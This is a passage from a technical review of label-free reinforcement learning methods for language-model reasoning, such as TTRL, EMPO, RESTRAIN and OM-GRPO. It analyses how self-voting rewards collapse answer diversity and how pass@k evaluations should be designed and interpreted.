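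The mean frequency reward is the sum of the squared shares, so an answer gets a positive advantage only if its share exceeds that sum. This can happen for a correct minority when the majority is small. If five rollouts agree on a wrong answer, four are correct and the other seven all give different answers, the sum is 0.19. The correct rollouts then get an advantage of +0.55, and the wrong majority gets twice that.

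A soft vote has the same effect as a hard vote when all the minority answers are equally common. The rewards then take only two values, which GRPO rescales to the same advantages a hard vote would give. In the group of ten on Problem B, the correct rollout gets an advantage of −1 under either vote if the four other mistakes differ from one another. The two votes also give the same advantages in any group with only two distinct answers, and such groups become more common as training narrows the range of answers.

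### Rewards that rise with confidence

He and colleagues extend their collapse theorem to rewards with a property they call reward-confidence monotonicity: a response that the model considers more likely also gets a higher reward. Let y* be a leading response and y′ a competitor whose reward is lower by Δ. A KL-penalized update then aims for

$$\frac{\pi'(y^*)}{\pi'(y')} = \frac{\pi(y^*)}{\pi(y')}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

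Because Δ is positive, the ratio grows, which keeps y* in the lead for the next update. He and colleagues call this a proof sketch. Taken literally, the property fails for votes, since an unlikely response can end in a popular answer. But the argument works if it compares answers instead of responses. A frequency reward then has the property for every pair of answers, whereas a hard vote has it only between the majority answer and the others. (Self-certainty needs a separate argument, because it rewards distance from a uniform distribution.)

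In the 16-rollout example, Δ between the wrong and correct answers starts at 0.25, compared with 1 under a hard vote. Δ approaches 1 as the majority grows, so the soft vote is slower only at the start. The table treats the 16 shares as the model's probabilities and applies the optimal update repeatedly with β = 1.

| Updates | Hard vote: wrong / correct | Pass@16 | Frequency reward: wrong / correct | Pass@16 |
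|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% / 25.0% | 0.99 | 50.0% / 25.0% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 73.1% / 13.4% | 0.90 | 58.4% / 22.7% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 95.3% / 2.4% | 0.32 | 79.1% / 13.1% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 99.3% / 0.3% | 0.05 | 94.6% / 3.6% | 0.44 |

Most of the difference is a delay that a shorter run of hard voting could reproduce. Softer voting also has a small real benefit, because when the wrong answer reaches 94.6%, the correct answer keeps 3.6% instead of the 2.7% it would have under a hard vote. The extra share comes from the four rarest answers.

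### EMPO: rewarding agreement in meaning

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the frequency reward in a method called Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). EMPO clusters rollouts by meaning, using text-matching rules for maths and a small language model for free-form answers. Each rollout's reward is the fraction of the question's rollouts that fall in its cluster. Clustering by meaning lets EMPO train on questions in fields such as physics and economics, where two correct answers may use different words.

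EMPO's stated aim is to minimize semantic entropy, the entropy of the distribution over clusters. But its average reward is the sum of the clusters' squared shares of the rollouts, which is the probability that two random rollouts agree. Both goals favour putting all the probability on one answer.

EMPO's main safeguard is to train only on problems whose semantic entropy lies between two thresholds. The upper threshold removes problems with scattered answers. The lower one removes problems where the model's answers already agree, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues say maintains diversity and avoids overconfidence. They also drop the KL penalty.

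How well the lower threshold protects diversity depends on its value. With seven rollouts, the number used for maths, a six-to-one split has an entropy of 0.41 nats. Any threshold below that removes only unanimous groups, which already have zero advantages. A threshold of 0.5 nats would also skip six-to-one splits, so updates would become less frequent as the minority shrank towards one rollout in seven. If the minority answer is correct and has a one-in-seven chance of being sampled, pass@16 is still 0.92. Training on other problems could lower it further, because the weights are shared.

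EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a set of maths benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 32.1% to 50.1%. These scores use greedy decoding, so they don't measure diversity. The next section covers a matched comparison of EMPO's pass@16. Zhang, Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to more consistent use of reasoning the model learned in pretraining, as the sharpening account would predict.

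### CuMa: skipping votes without a winner

A hard vote is least reliable when all the answers differ. If eight rollouts give eight answers, a tie-break picks one, and GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) finds that weak models often start out this way. In its experiments, groups of rollouts from Qwen2.5-0.5B often contained no correct answer early in training, and TTRL reduced the model's MATH-500 score from 23.4% to zero.

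Their method, CuMa, skips any problem where no answer appears at least twice. It also sorts problems into five difficulty levels, trains on the easiest first, and adds extra problems written by a language model. The ordering addresses a weakness they measured in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which did worse as they added harder problems to its training data and had nearly collapsed once the data included the fourth level.

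The mask is a very mild form of selection. If eight rollouts choose at random among 100 answers, at least two agree about 25% of the time, and their shared answer becomes the pseudo-label. A frequency reward makes the mask unnecessary, because eight different answers all get the same reward and therefore zero advantage. The mask also does nothing in the 16-rollout example, because eight rollouts agree.

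On the smallest model, CuMa scored 32.8% on MATH-500, close to the 33.8% from training with true labels. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 74.0%, compared with 73.6% for TTRL. The gains are less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. On GPQA, the smallest model fell from 28.8% to 22.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The main comparison includes only the complete method, so it doesn't show how much the mask contributes. Starting with easy problems probably matters more than the mask for correct minority answers, because it delays training on the problems where the vote is most often wrong.

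### RESTRAIN: spreading the vote and penalizing weak consensus

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses low-consensus problems instead of skipping them. It treats each distinct answer in turn as the pseudo-label, computes GRPO advantages for each, and averages them with weights that depend on the answers' frequencies. With weights proportional to frequency, the correct rollouts in the 16-rollout example get an advantage of −0.13 and the wrong majority gets +0.29. These advantages are smaller than EMPO's, but their ratio is almost the same.

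RESTRAIN sets the weights with a Gaussian function of frequency. Yu and colleagues call the function monotonic, so its peak must be at a frequency of 1. With that peak, the correct rollouts have a negative advantage whatever the curve's width. A peak at 0.4 and a width of 0.125 would make the advantage slightly positive, but the weights would then fall at frequencies above 0.4.

If the most common answer gets fewer than κ votes, RESTRAIN sets all rewards to zero and gives every rollout the same negative advantage, −δ. Yu and colleagues expect this to encourage other lines of reasoning. Within one group it does, because it moves probability to responses that the model didn't sample. Averaged over many groups, however, it has another effect. Let M be the number of votes for the top answer. If clipping is ignored, then

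$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[M<\kappa]\,\sum_i \nabla \ln \pi(y_i)\Big] = \nabla P(M<\kappa)$$

so the penalty pushes down the probability of a weak consensus. In other words, it trains the model to agree with itself, without specifying on which answer.

The third component scales all updates on a problem by a weight based on how strongly the base model's answers agreed. Yu and colleagues compute the weights once and then freeze them, which worked better than updating them during training. A problem's weight therefore cannot increase as the model grows more confident. But if a wrong answer was already popular before training, the problem keeps its high weight throughout.

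After training on DAPO-14k, Qwen3-4B-Base had an average pass@1 of 51.0% on six benchmarks with RESTRAIN, 42.2% with TTRL and 51.4% with true labels. The near-tie with true labels depends on MMLU-STEM, where RESTRAIN scored 80.9% and true labels 73.7%. On the other five, RESTRAIN averaged 44.9%, still substantially above TTRL's 38.7% but below the 46.9% with true labels. The main tables average 16 samples per question, which would also be enough to calculate pass@16.

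### CoVo: scoring the steps before the answer

Frequency doesn't have to determine the reward. CoVo, the method in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), looks at whether a rollout's intermediate steps point towards its own final answer. Consistency is high if they do, and volatility is high if they drift towards other candidates. With G the set of rollouts that share an answer, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{|G|}\left\lVert \sum_{i\in G} c_i\,(\cos v_i,\ \sin v_i)\right\rVert + r_{\text{cur}}$$

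where $c_i$ is consistency, $v_i$ is volatility and $r_{\text{cur}}$ is a bonus for exploration. Each rollout becomes an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose direction is its volatility. Averaging arrows that point in different directions gives a shorter one.

The sum is divided by the size of G, so an answer doesn't score higher just because it is popular. In the 16-rollout example, suppose the correct rollouts have a consistency of 0.9 and equal volatility. The wrong majority has a consistency of 0.6, with volatility of 0.2 for half of its rollouts and 1.0 for the other half. The correct answer then scores 0.9 and the wrong majority 0.55. If the other answers score 0.5 and the bonus is the same for all rollouts, the correct rollouts get an advantage of +1.72 and the wrong majority −0.46.

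CoVo can therefore reverse the vote on a problem like B if correct reasoning is steadier. In tests on four reasoning datasets, correct and incorrect responses differed clearly on both measures, and the accuracy of CoVo's rewards stayed high and was more stable than under TTRL or EMPO. But because the reward still depends on the model's own probabilities, CoVo may reward a confident mistake in which every step points towards the wrong answer. He et al. list CoVo among label-free rewards, but tested neither CoVo nor EMPO in their comparison of five rewards.

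### OM-GRPO: leaving the answer out of the update

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first describes a collapse like the one in Ding's theory. Under majority voting, Qwen3-1.7B-Base came to answer 1 to nearly every problem, though only about 2.4% of the true answers were 1. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, while the reward rose almost to its maximum. The answer tokens moved away from the reference model much faster than the reasoning tokens.

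OM-GRPO, or outcome-masked GRPO, excludes the tokens inside the final answer box from the update. The advantage still applies to the reasoning and the formatting around the answer. This makes it harder for the model to learn to answer 1 to every problem, but it doesn't help when the correct answer is in the minority, because the reasoning that leads to it still gets a negative advantage.

The paper's proof that masking prevents collapse is not conclusive, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. Its experiments are more convincing. Training stayed stable when answer tokens received 25% of the usual update, declined slowly at 50% and collapsed quickly at 75%.

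OM-GRPO's reward combines a point for a readable answer with that answer's share of the votes in an enlarged pool. To build the pool, OM-GRPO shows the model each pair of solutions in both orders and asks for a short final answer each time. Eight rollouts give 56 comparisons, which together with the eight original answers make 64 votes, and the model writes no more long solutions.

These comparisons can help a correct minority more than softening the vote does. With 16 rollouts, the pool has 256 votes. Suppose the model repeats the answer when both solutions agree, and picks either one equally often when they give different wrong answers. If it picks the correct answer in half of the pairs with one correct and one wrong solution, each answer's expected share of the pool stays the same. If it does so in about 70% of those pairs, the correct rollouts' advantage becomes positive, and at 90%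 the correct answer ties with the wrong majority answer, each with 40% of the pool.

Ye and colleagues report a rate of around 90% during training, but that is an average over all problems. The rate is probably lower on problems where the model prefers a wrong answer.

The next table gives average accuracy and average pass@k over five maths tests, calculated from their results. Here k is 16 for AIME 2024 and 2025, 8 for AMC, and 4 for MATH-500 and GSM8K.

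| Model and training set | Before training | Majority vote | OM-GRPO | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, MATH | 27.3 / 49.6 | 34.9 / 52.5 | 38.4 / 55.5 | 38.7 / 55.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 27.6 / 46.3 | 31.4 / 42.2 | 32.2 / 46.3 | 32.0 / 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 29.7 / 56.8 | 43.1 / 61.5 | 46.9 / 62.1 | 48.4 / 62.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, test problems | 27.3 / 49.6 | 38.0 / 47.3 | 41.5 / 52.3 | – |
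| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, test problems | 27.6 / 46.3 | 33.2 / 37.0 | 34.2 / 44.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, test problems | 29.7 / 56.8 | 46.9 / 52.2 | 46.8 / 55.2 | – |

After training on MATH, OM-GRPO's pass@k was at least as high as the untrained model's in all three cases. After training on the test problems, OM-GRPO still beat majority voting on pass@k every time, but it was below the untrained model in two of the three cases. The last row is the most informative because the two methods have almost equal accuracy there, and OM-GRPO is 3.0 points ahead on pass@k.

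Ye and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on three competitions released after the model. Average pass@16 was 18.2% after training with OM-GRPO, 6.5% with majority voting and 15.2% with true labels. They report no score for the untrained model, so the results show that OM-GRPO did better than the other two training methods, but not whether it preserved the model's original pass@16.

The number of distinct answers per problem followed a similar pattern on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. It fell towards one under majority voting but stayed higher under OM-GRPO, close to the level with true labels, with or without the pairwise comparisons. Masking therefore seems to explain most of the stability. However, having more distinct answers doesn't guarantee that one of them is correct.

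The soft reward contributed least to accuracy. Replacing it with a hard vote lowered the average over nine benchmarks by 0.2 to 0.6 points, while removing the mask lowered the average by 0.5 to 1.1 points. These tests measured only accuracy, so the soft reward's effect on pass@k is unknown.

In another test, Ye and colleagues tracked 3,795 problems that the untrained model had failed in all eight attempts. The model solved about 65% of them at least once during training. Repeated attempts would raise that figure even if the model learned nothing, so it needs the same kind of control as Chen and colleagues' count of newly solvable problems.

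### Weighting votes by calibrated confidence

A model is calibrated if, for example, answers that make up 70% of its rollouts are right 70% of the time. With some labelled problems, a trainer could estimate how often an answer with a given share is right, and use that probability as the reward. But if the estimate always rises with the share, more common answers still get higher rewards, so calibration alone can't make the correct answer in the 16-rollout example overtake the wrong one.

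GRPO also cancels the part of the correction that scales all of a problem's rewards equally, because it divides by their standard deviation. Halving every reward on a doubtful problem, for example, leaves its advantages unchanged. A confidence weight has to multiply the advantages instead, as RESTRAIN's problem weights do.

Any estimate made before training also becomes outdated as the model sharpens. In the two-problem example, the majority answers start with an average share of 40% and are right on one problem, so the model is slightly underconfident. After complete sharpening, the average share is 100%, but the vote is still right only half the time. If majorities never change, the final overconfidence equals the fraction of problems whose majority answer was wrong at the start. It can become much worse if majorities change, as in the run that ended with the answer 1, where agreement approached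 100% at an accuracy of 2.4%.

The evidence on calibration is mostly indirect:

- For EMPO, Zhang, Wu and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between semantic entropy and accuracy. That can help rank problems by reliability, but the correlation could stay strong while the model becomes overconfident on all of them.
- Yu and colleagues come closest to a calibration curve. For two untrained models, they plot the accuracy of the majority answer against its number of votes, and find that it drops sharply when few rollouts agree. The curve describes the models before RESTRAIN changes them.
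- CoVo's reward accuracy measures whether the rewards are right, and CuMa's main results cover only benchmark accuracy. Neither compares confidence with correctness.
- Ye and colleagues call their pairwise reward calibrated, but what they measure is how often the top-voted answer is correct. The comparisons improved this on all three models, most clearly in the early and middle stages of training.

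One could test this directly by recomputing Yu and colleagues' curve at several points during training, on labelled problems held out of training. Pass@k, computed from the same rollouts, would show whether correct minority answers disappear before or after the model becomes overconfident.

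## What the pass@k measurements can and cannot show

The remedies were tested with different models, training sets and values of k, so we can't rank them from these results. The closest thing to a fair comparison is an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH-500 problems with five label-free methods, using the same number of rollouts and the same tests for each.

### Five methods on one model

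The table gives pass@1 on the three tests, followed by pass@16, all as percentages.

| Method | Pass@1, MATH-500 | Pass@1, AIME 2024 | Pass@1, AIME 2025 | Pass@16, MATH-500 | Pass@16, AIME 2024 | Pass@16, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.4 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 89.6 | 32.4 | 30.0 |
| TTRL | 79.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 83.2 | 28.0 | 29.9 |
| EMPO | 79.9 | 11.8 | 9.5 | 88.9 | 31.6 | 26.3 |
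| Co-Reward | 77.6 | 13.6 | 10.5 | 89.2 | 25.9 | 30.3 |
| ECHO | 78.5 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 86.4 | 30.6 | 31.7 |
| EVOL-RL | 79.8 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 93.8 | 43.2 | 41.9 |

Every method raises pass@1 on MATH-500 by at least 10 points, but only EVOL-RL beats the base model's pass@16 on AIME 2024. The other four are hard to rank because their order changes between benchmarks. EMPO has the highest pass@16 of the four on AIME 2024 but the lowest on AIME 2025, while Co-Reward has the lowest on AIME 2024 but the highest on MATH-500.

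Zhou and colleagues, who developed EVOL-RL, ran this comparison and did not tune each rival method separately. EMPO and Co-Reward kept their own rewards but used a shared training setup, and ECHO used its published default settings. For EVOL-RL, they tried five widths for the reward bands on these problems, and the default gave the best average pass@16. A rival might score higher with similar tuning.

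TTRL's pass@16 on MATH-500 is also uncertain. The table gives 83.2%, but the same paper's analysis of the training run gives 88.5% at step 105 and 88.0% at step 180. Different checkpoints or sampling settings might explain the discrepancy. At 88.0%, TTRL trails the base model by 1.6 points instead of 6.4. For EVOL-RL, the table and the analysis agree to within 0.1 points.

The same number of rollouts can take different amounts of computation. At step 105, EVOL-RL's responses averaged 1,983 tokens and TTRL's averaged 488, so 16 attempts from EVOL-RL took about as many tokens as 65 from TTRL. On a fixed token budget, the relevant comparison would be EVOL-RL's pass@16 against TTRL's pass@65, which might remove part of EVOL-RL's lead.

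Zhou and colleagues ran a second comparison on the larger MATH training set, with two confidence rewards and an older self-consistency method. On AIME 2024, all three had a pass@16 between 30.4% and 31.4%, less than two-thirds of a problem below the base model's 32.4%, while TTRL fell to 23.2%. The reward for low token entropy also raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 67.4% to 76.0%, so it did about as well as most of the dedicated remedies in the table above, at least for the length of this run. The reward for high response probability left pass@1 on MATH-500 unchanged, so it may have kept pass@16 only by changing the model very little.

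### How much 30 problems can show

An AIME test has only 30 problems, so a pass@16 of 32.4% has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of up to 8.5 points from the choice of problems alone. Another 30 problems of the same difficulty could plausibly give anything from 16% to 49%.

Testing two models on the same problems removes much of this error, because a hard problem tends to be hard for both. But some of the difference can still be luck. EVOL-RL leads the base model on AIME 2024 by 10.8 points, or slightly more than three problems. Suppose for simplicity that each model either solves a problem or doesn't, and that EVOL-RL solves every problem the base model solves, plus three more. If the models were equally good and differed on three problems, the same model would solve all three a quarter of the time.

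AIME 2025 adds a lead of between three and four problems. A net gain of seven problems over both tests would occur by chance only 1.6% of the time if none were lost, but 6.5% of the time if nine were gained and two lost. The statistical case is much stronger on MATH-500, where the lead of 4.2 points is 21 problems, but the model trained on that test's problems.

Random variation between rollouts also adds noise. With 32 rollouts per problem, a problem with no correct answers contributes 0 to pass@16, and a problem with one correct answer contributes 0.5. One lucky rollout on an otherwise unsolved problem therefore raises the score on a 30-problem test by 1.7 points. If each rollout has a 1 in 32 chance of being correct on each of ten problems, those ten alone give the score a standard error of 3.4 points, which is more than half of the spread between the four weaker methods on AIME 2024.

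These calculations don't cover differences between training runs, which only repeated runs can reveal. But EVOL-RL's gains on the 4-billion-parameter model recur with all three of its training sets, so a single lucky run is unlikely to explain them.

Ye and colleagues helpfully report an error range for almost every accuracy score, but these ranges seem to cover only part of the uncertainty. For OM-GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they report 5.62% ± 1.8 on AIME 2024. At that accuracy, the choice of problems alone could produce a standard error of up to 4.2 points.

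For baselines that collapse, they also report results from the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, which favors those baselines on accuracy. If the pass@k scores come from the same checkpoints, those scores describe models that have not yet collapsed and show little about the effect of longer training.

### Correct answers by luck

Pass@k counts a correct final answer even if the model guessed it. The table shows how often at least one of k random guesses would be correct if every possible answer were equally likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

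| k | Four options | Ten options | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 68% | 34% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 99% | 81% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 100% | 99.9% | 6.2% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 64% |

GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 99% at k = 16, while the base model in the matched comparison scores 85.6%. A score below that of random guessing partly measures how widely the model spreads its guesses.

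Pass@16 on multiple-choice questions can fall even when a model has lost no knowledge. Suppose a model guesses on every question, picking one option 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. If its most common answer is right on a quarter of the questions, pass@1 is 25% and pass@16 is 86%. If training raises that answer's share to 85%, pass@1 stays at 25% but pass@16 falls to 67%. Changes in how concentrated the guesses are could explain part of TTRL's drop on GPQA from 85.6% to 75.9%, and part of EVOL-RL's rise to 89.1%.

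Pass@k is easier to interpret when questions have more answer options and k is smaller. After training Qwen3-8B-Base on the MATH training set, Zhou and colleagues measured pass@4 on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options. It was 74.5% for the base model, 73.9% for TTRL and 78.5% for EVOL-RL. On SuperGPQA, a test covering 285 graduate disciplines, the figures were 54.1%, 53.3% and 57.0%. TTRL lowered pass@4 by less than one point on each test, while raising pass@1 by 6.1 points on MMLU-Pro and 3.2 on SuperGPQA.

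On AIME, lucky guesses hardly matter at k = 16, but they matter a lot at the large k needed to find rare solutions. A model that guesses at random on a quarter of 1,024 attempts would guess the right answer to 23% of the problems. If it can first narrow the 1,000 possible answers to 100, it needs only 64 guesses to succeed 47% of the time.

### Beyond k = 16

A lead at k = 16 doesn't guarantee a lead at larger k. Suppose the base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 50% but lowers the second to zero. Averaged over the two problems, the trained model has the higher pass@k at k = 16, but the base model has the higher pass@k from k = 21 onward because it can still solve the second problem.

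| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.035 | 0.42 | 0.997 |
| Trained model | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trained model scores higher on both of the usual measures, but the base model overtakes it at k = 21. EVOL-RL's results at k = 16 cannot show whether its base model would also overtake the trained model at a larger k.

The existing 32 rollouts are too few to distinguish between them. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 72% chance that 32 attempts produce no correct answer, yet the problem's pass@256 is 0.92.

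He and colleagues measure pass@k up to k = 256, but they discuss it as a way to choose a base model. For seven models, they subtract pass@1 from pass@256 on AIME 2024 and test whether the difference predicts how much each model will gain from labelled training. The difference predicts this gain less well than the number of label-free training steps a model completes before it collapses. These results can help a trainer choose which model to start from, but they don't show whether label-free training has made the model lose any rare solutions.

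They also compare TTRL with a majority vote over up to 1,024 samples from the untrained model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vote is right 50.8% of the time, while a single answer after TTRL is right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures are 37.3% and 48.9%. He and colleagues conclude that TTRL lets the model solve a broader range of problems.

As Zuo and colleagues' results also showed, TTRL does more than copy the initial majority. But a problem counts as failed in the majority vote if the correct answer comes second, even though a single correct answer is enough for pass@1,024. A broader range, as measured by pass@k, would require a score above the base model's pass@1,024. He and colleagues also say the test is AIME 2024, but it was probably AMC. *ETTRL* lists exactly 48.9% for TTRL with the smaller model on AMC, and only 15.8% on AIME 2024.

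Most label-free studies measure pass@k only up to k = 16 or 32. The next table lists comparisons with the base model at k of 64 or more, six from training without labels and three from training with them.

| Training | Model and test | k | Is the base model ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no labels | Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 64 | No (75.9 against 85.5) |
| Majority vote, no labels | Qwen3-8B-Base, AMC | 64 | Yes (86.8 against 85.5) |
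| Co-rewarding-I, no labels | Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 64 | Yes (75.9 against 73.5) |
| Co-rewarding-I, no labels | Qwen3-8B-Base, AMC | 64 | Yes (86.8 against 84.3) |
| Co-rewarding-II, no labels | Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 64 | No (75.9 against 88.0) |
| Co-rewarding-II, no labels | Qwen3-8B-Base, AMC | 64 | No (86.8 against 91.6) |
| RLVR | A 32-billion-parameter model, Minerva | 128 | Yes, by about 9 points |
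| GRPO with labels | Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 256 | Yes (at least 50 against under 50) |
| GRPO with labels and an adaptive entropy bonus | Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 128 | No (under 50 against at least 50) |

The last two rows come from *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025), which adjusts the strength of the entropy bonus during training. It reports how many attempts each model needs for its pass@k to reach 50%. On AIME 2025, the base model needs 256, and the model trained with plain GRPO doesn't reach 50% within 256. With the adaptive bonus, 64 attempts are enough, and pass@256 is 62.8%.

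A threshold like this can make a small difference look large. At k = 32, plain GRPO trails the base model by 1.0 point on AIME 2024 and 1.2 on AIME 2025, or about a third of a problem on each test. The adaptive bonus leads the base model by much more at the same k, 15.2 and 13.4 points. But the study picked each method's checkpoint by its pass@1 on AIME 2025, so AIME 2024 is the fairer test.

The label-free rows all come from one study with 83 questions, each worth 1.2 points. Three of the differences amount to two questions or fewer. The two gains on Qwen2.5-7B are larger, but poor answer formatting may have lowered that model's score before training. The evidence that a label-free remedy preserves diversity at k = 64 is therefore weak, and none of these rows covers k = 256.

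### Better measurements

Checking the reasoning would remove most of the lucky answers. A solution would count as correct only if a second model, or a person, also accepted the steps that lead to the answer. Even an imperfect checker would help. If all 1,024 attempts on an AIME problem are guesses and the checker accepts 5% of the lucky ones, the chance of wrongly counting the problem as solved falls from 64% to 5%. The checker can also make a solved problem look unsolved by rejecting correct solutions. This matters most for problems with only one or two correct solutions, which a person could check.

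Counting distinct correct approaches would measure the variety that pass@k does not. Zhou and colleagues used the judge model to compare pairs of correct AIME 2024 solutions. They hid which checkpoint each solution came from, asked the model about each pair in both orders, and kept only the pairs on which the two judgments agreed. The share of pairs with different approaches rose from 11.1% at the start of the run to 14.3% partway through and 22.2% at the end.

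The 11.1% figure probably comes from one or two pairs. There were 25 correct pairs before training, and no whole number out of 25 gives 11.1%. If the figure is a simple share of the pairs that passed the order check, it must be 1 out of 9 or 2 out of 18.

The share of pairs that differ can also double without any new approach appearing. If a model solves a problem in two ways, with shares of 94% and 6%, then 11% of pairs differ. If the shares shift to 87% and 13%, about 23% of pairs differ. Counting the approaches would distinguish such a shift from a new approach, but only if each model contributes the same number of correct solutions. Otherwise the more accurate model has more chances to produce a rare approach.

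Confidence intervals for pass@k should account for variation across problems, rollouts and training runs. One can estimate the variation across problems by resampling them with replacement a few thousand times and recomputing the difference between two models each time. Both models must use the same resampled set so that the comparison stays matched. New rollouts and repeated training runs show how much variation the other two sources add.

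These intervals would be wide on AIME. Suppose two models disagree on 15% of problems and one of them is truly 5 points better. Detecting this lead in four out of five experiments at the usual 5% significance level would take about 460 problems, or about fifteen AIME sets of 30 problems each.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would train one base model with every remedy, using at least three random seeds for each. All methods would get the same amount of computation, measured in both tokens and updates. That total should include computation that a count of rollouts leaves out, such as generating a teacher's answers, making pairwise comparisons and computing EVOL-RL's embeddings, which takes about 100 seconds per step. Each method should also get the same number of trial runs for choosing its settings, using a separate set of problems.

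A remedy should be compared with training by plain majority voting, ordinary training with true labels, and two simpler alternatives that it must beat to justify its extra complexity. The first alternative is to stop plain-voting training when it reaches the same pass@1 as the remedy. The second is to split the attempts between the base model and the model trained by plain voting.

Every plot would show pass@k from k = 1 to 1,024 for the trained models and the base model, with uncertainty intervals. Training problems and unseen problems need separate plots because sharpening affects them very differently. The unseen problems should be newer than the model, because the answers to older ones may have been in its pretraining data. A second set of 1,024 attempts from the base model would provide the control needed for Chen and colleagues' count of newly solvable problems.

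At 1,024 attempts per problem, testing ten methods with three seeds on 460 problems takes about 14 million responses. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 14 billion tokens, roughly twice what He and colleagues calculate for labelled training of their seven models. Most of this sampling is avoidable. If five of the first 64 attempts on a problem are correct, its pass@1,024 is almost certainly close to 1, so only problems with fewer successes need all 1,024 attempts.

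If a remedy preserves diversity, its curve should stay at or above the base model's up to k = 1,024, even after the reasoning is checked. If the curve started higher but crossed below the base model's at k = 200, the remedy would have either delayed the loss of rare solutions or limited it to the rarest ones. Repeating the measurement at several points in training would show which, because a delayed loss would move the crossing to smaller k as training continued.
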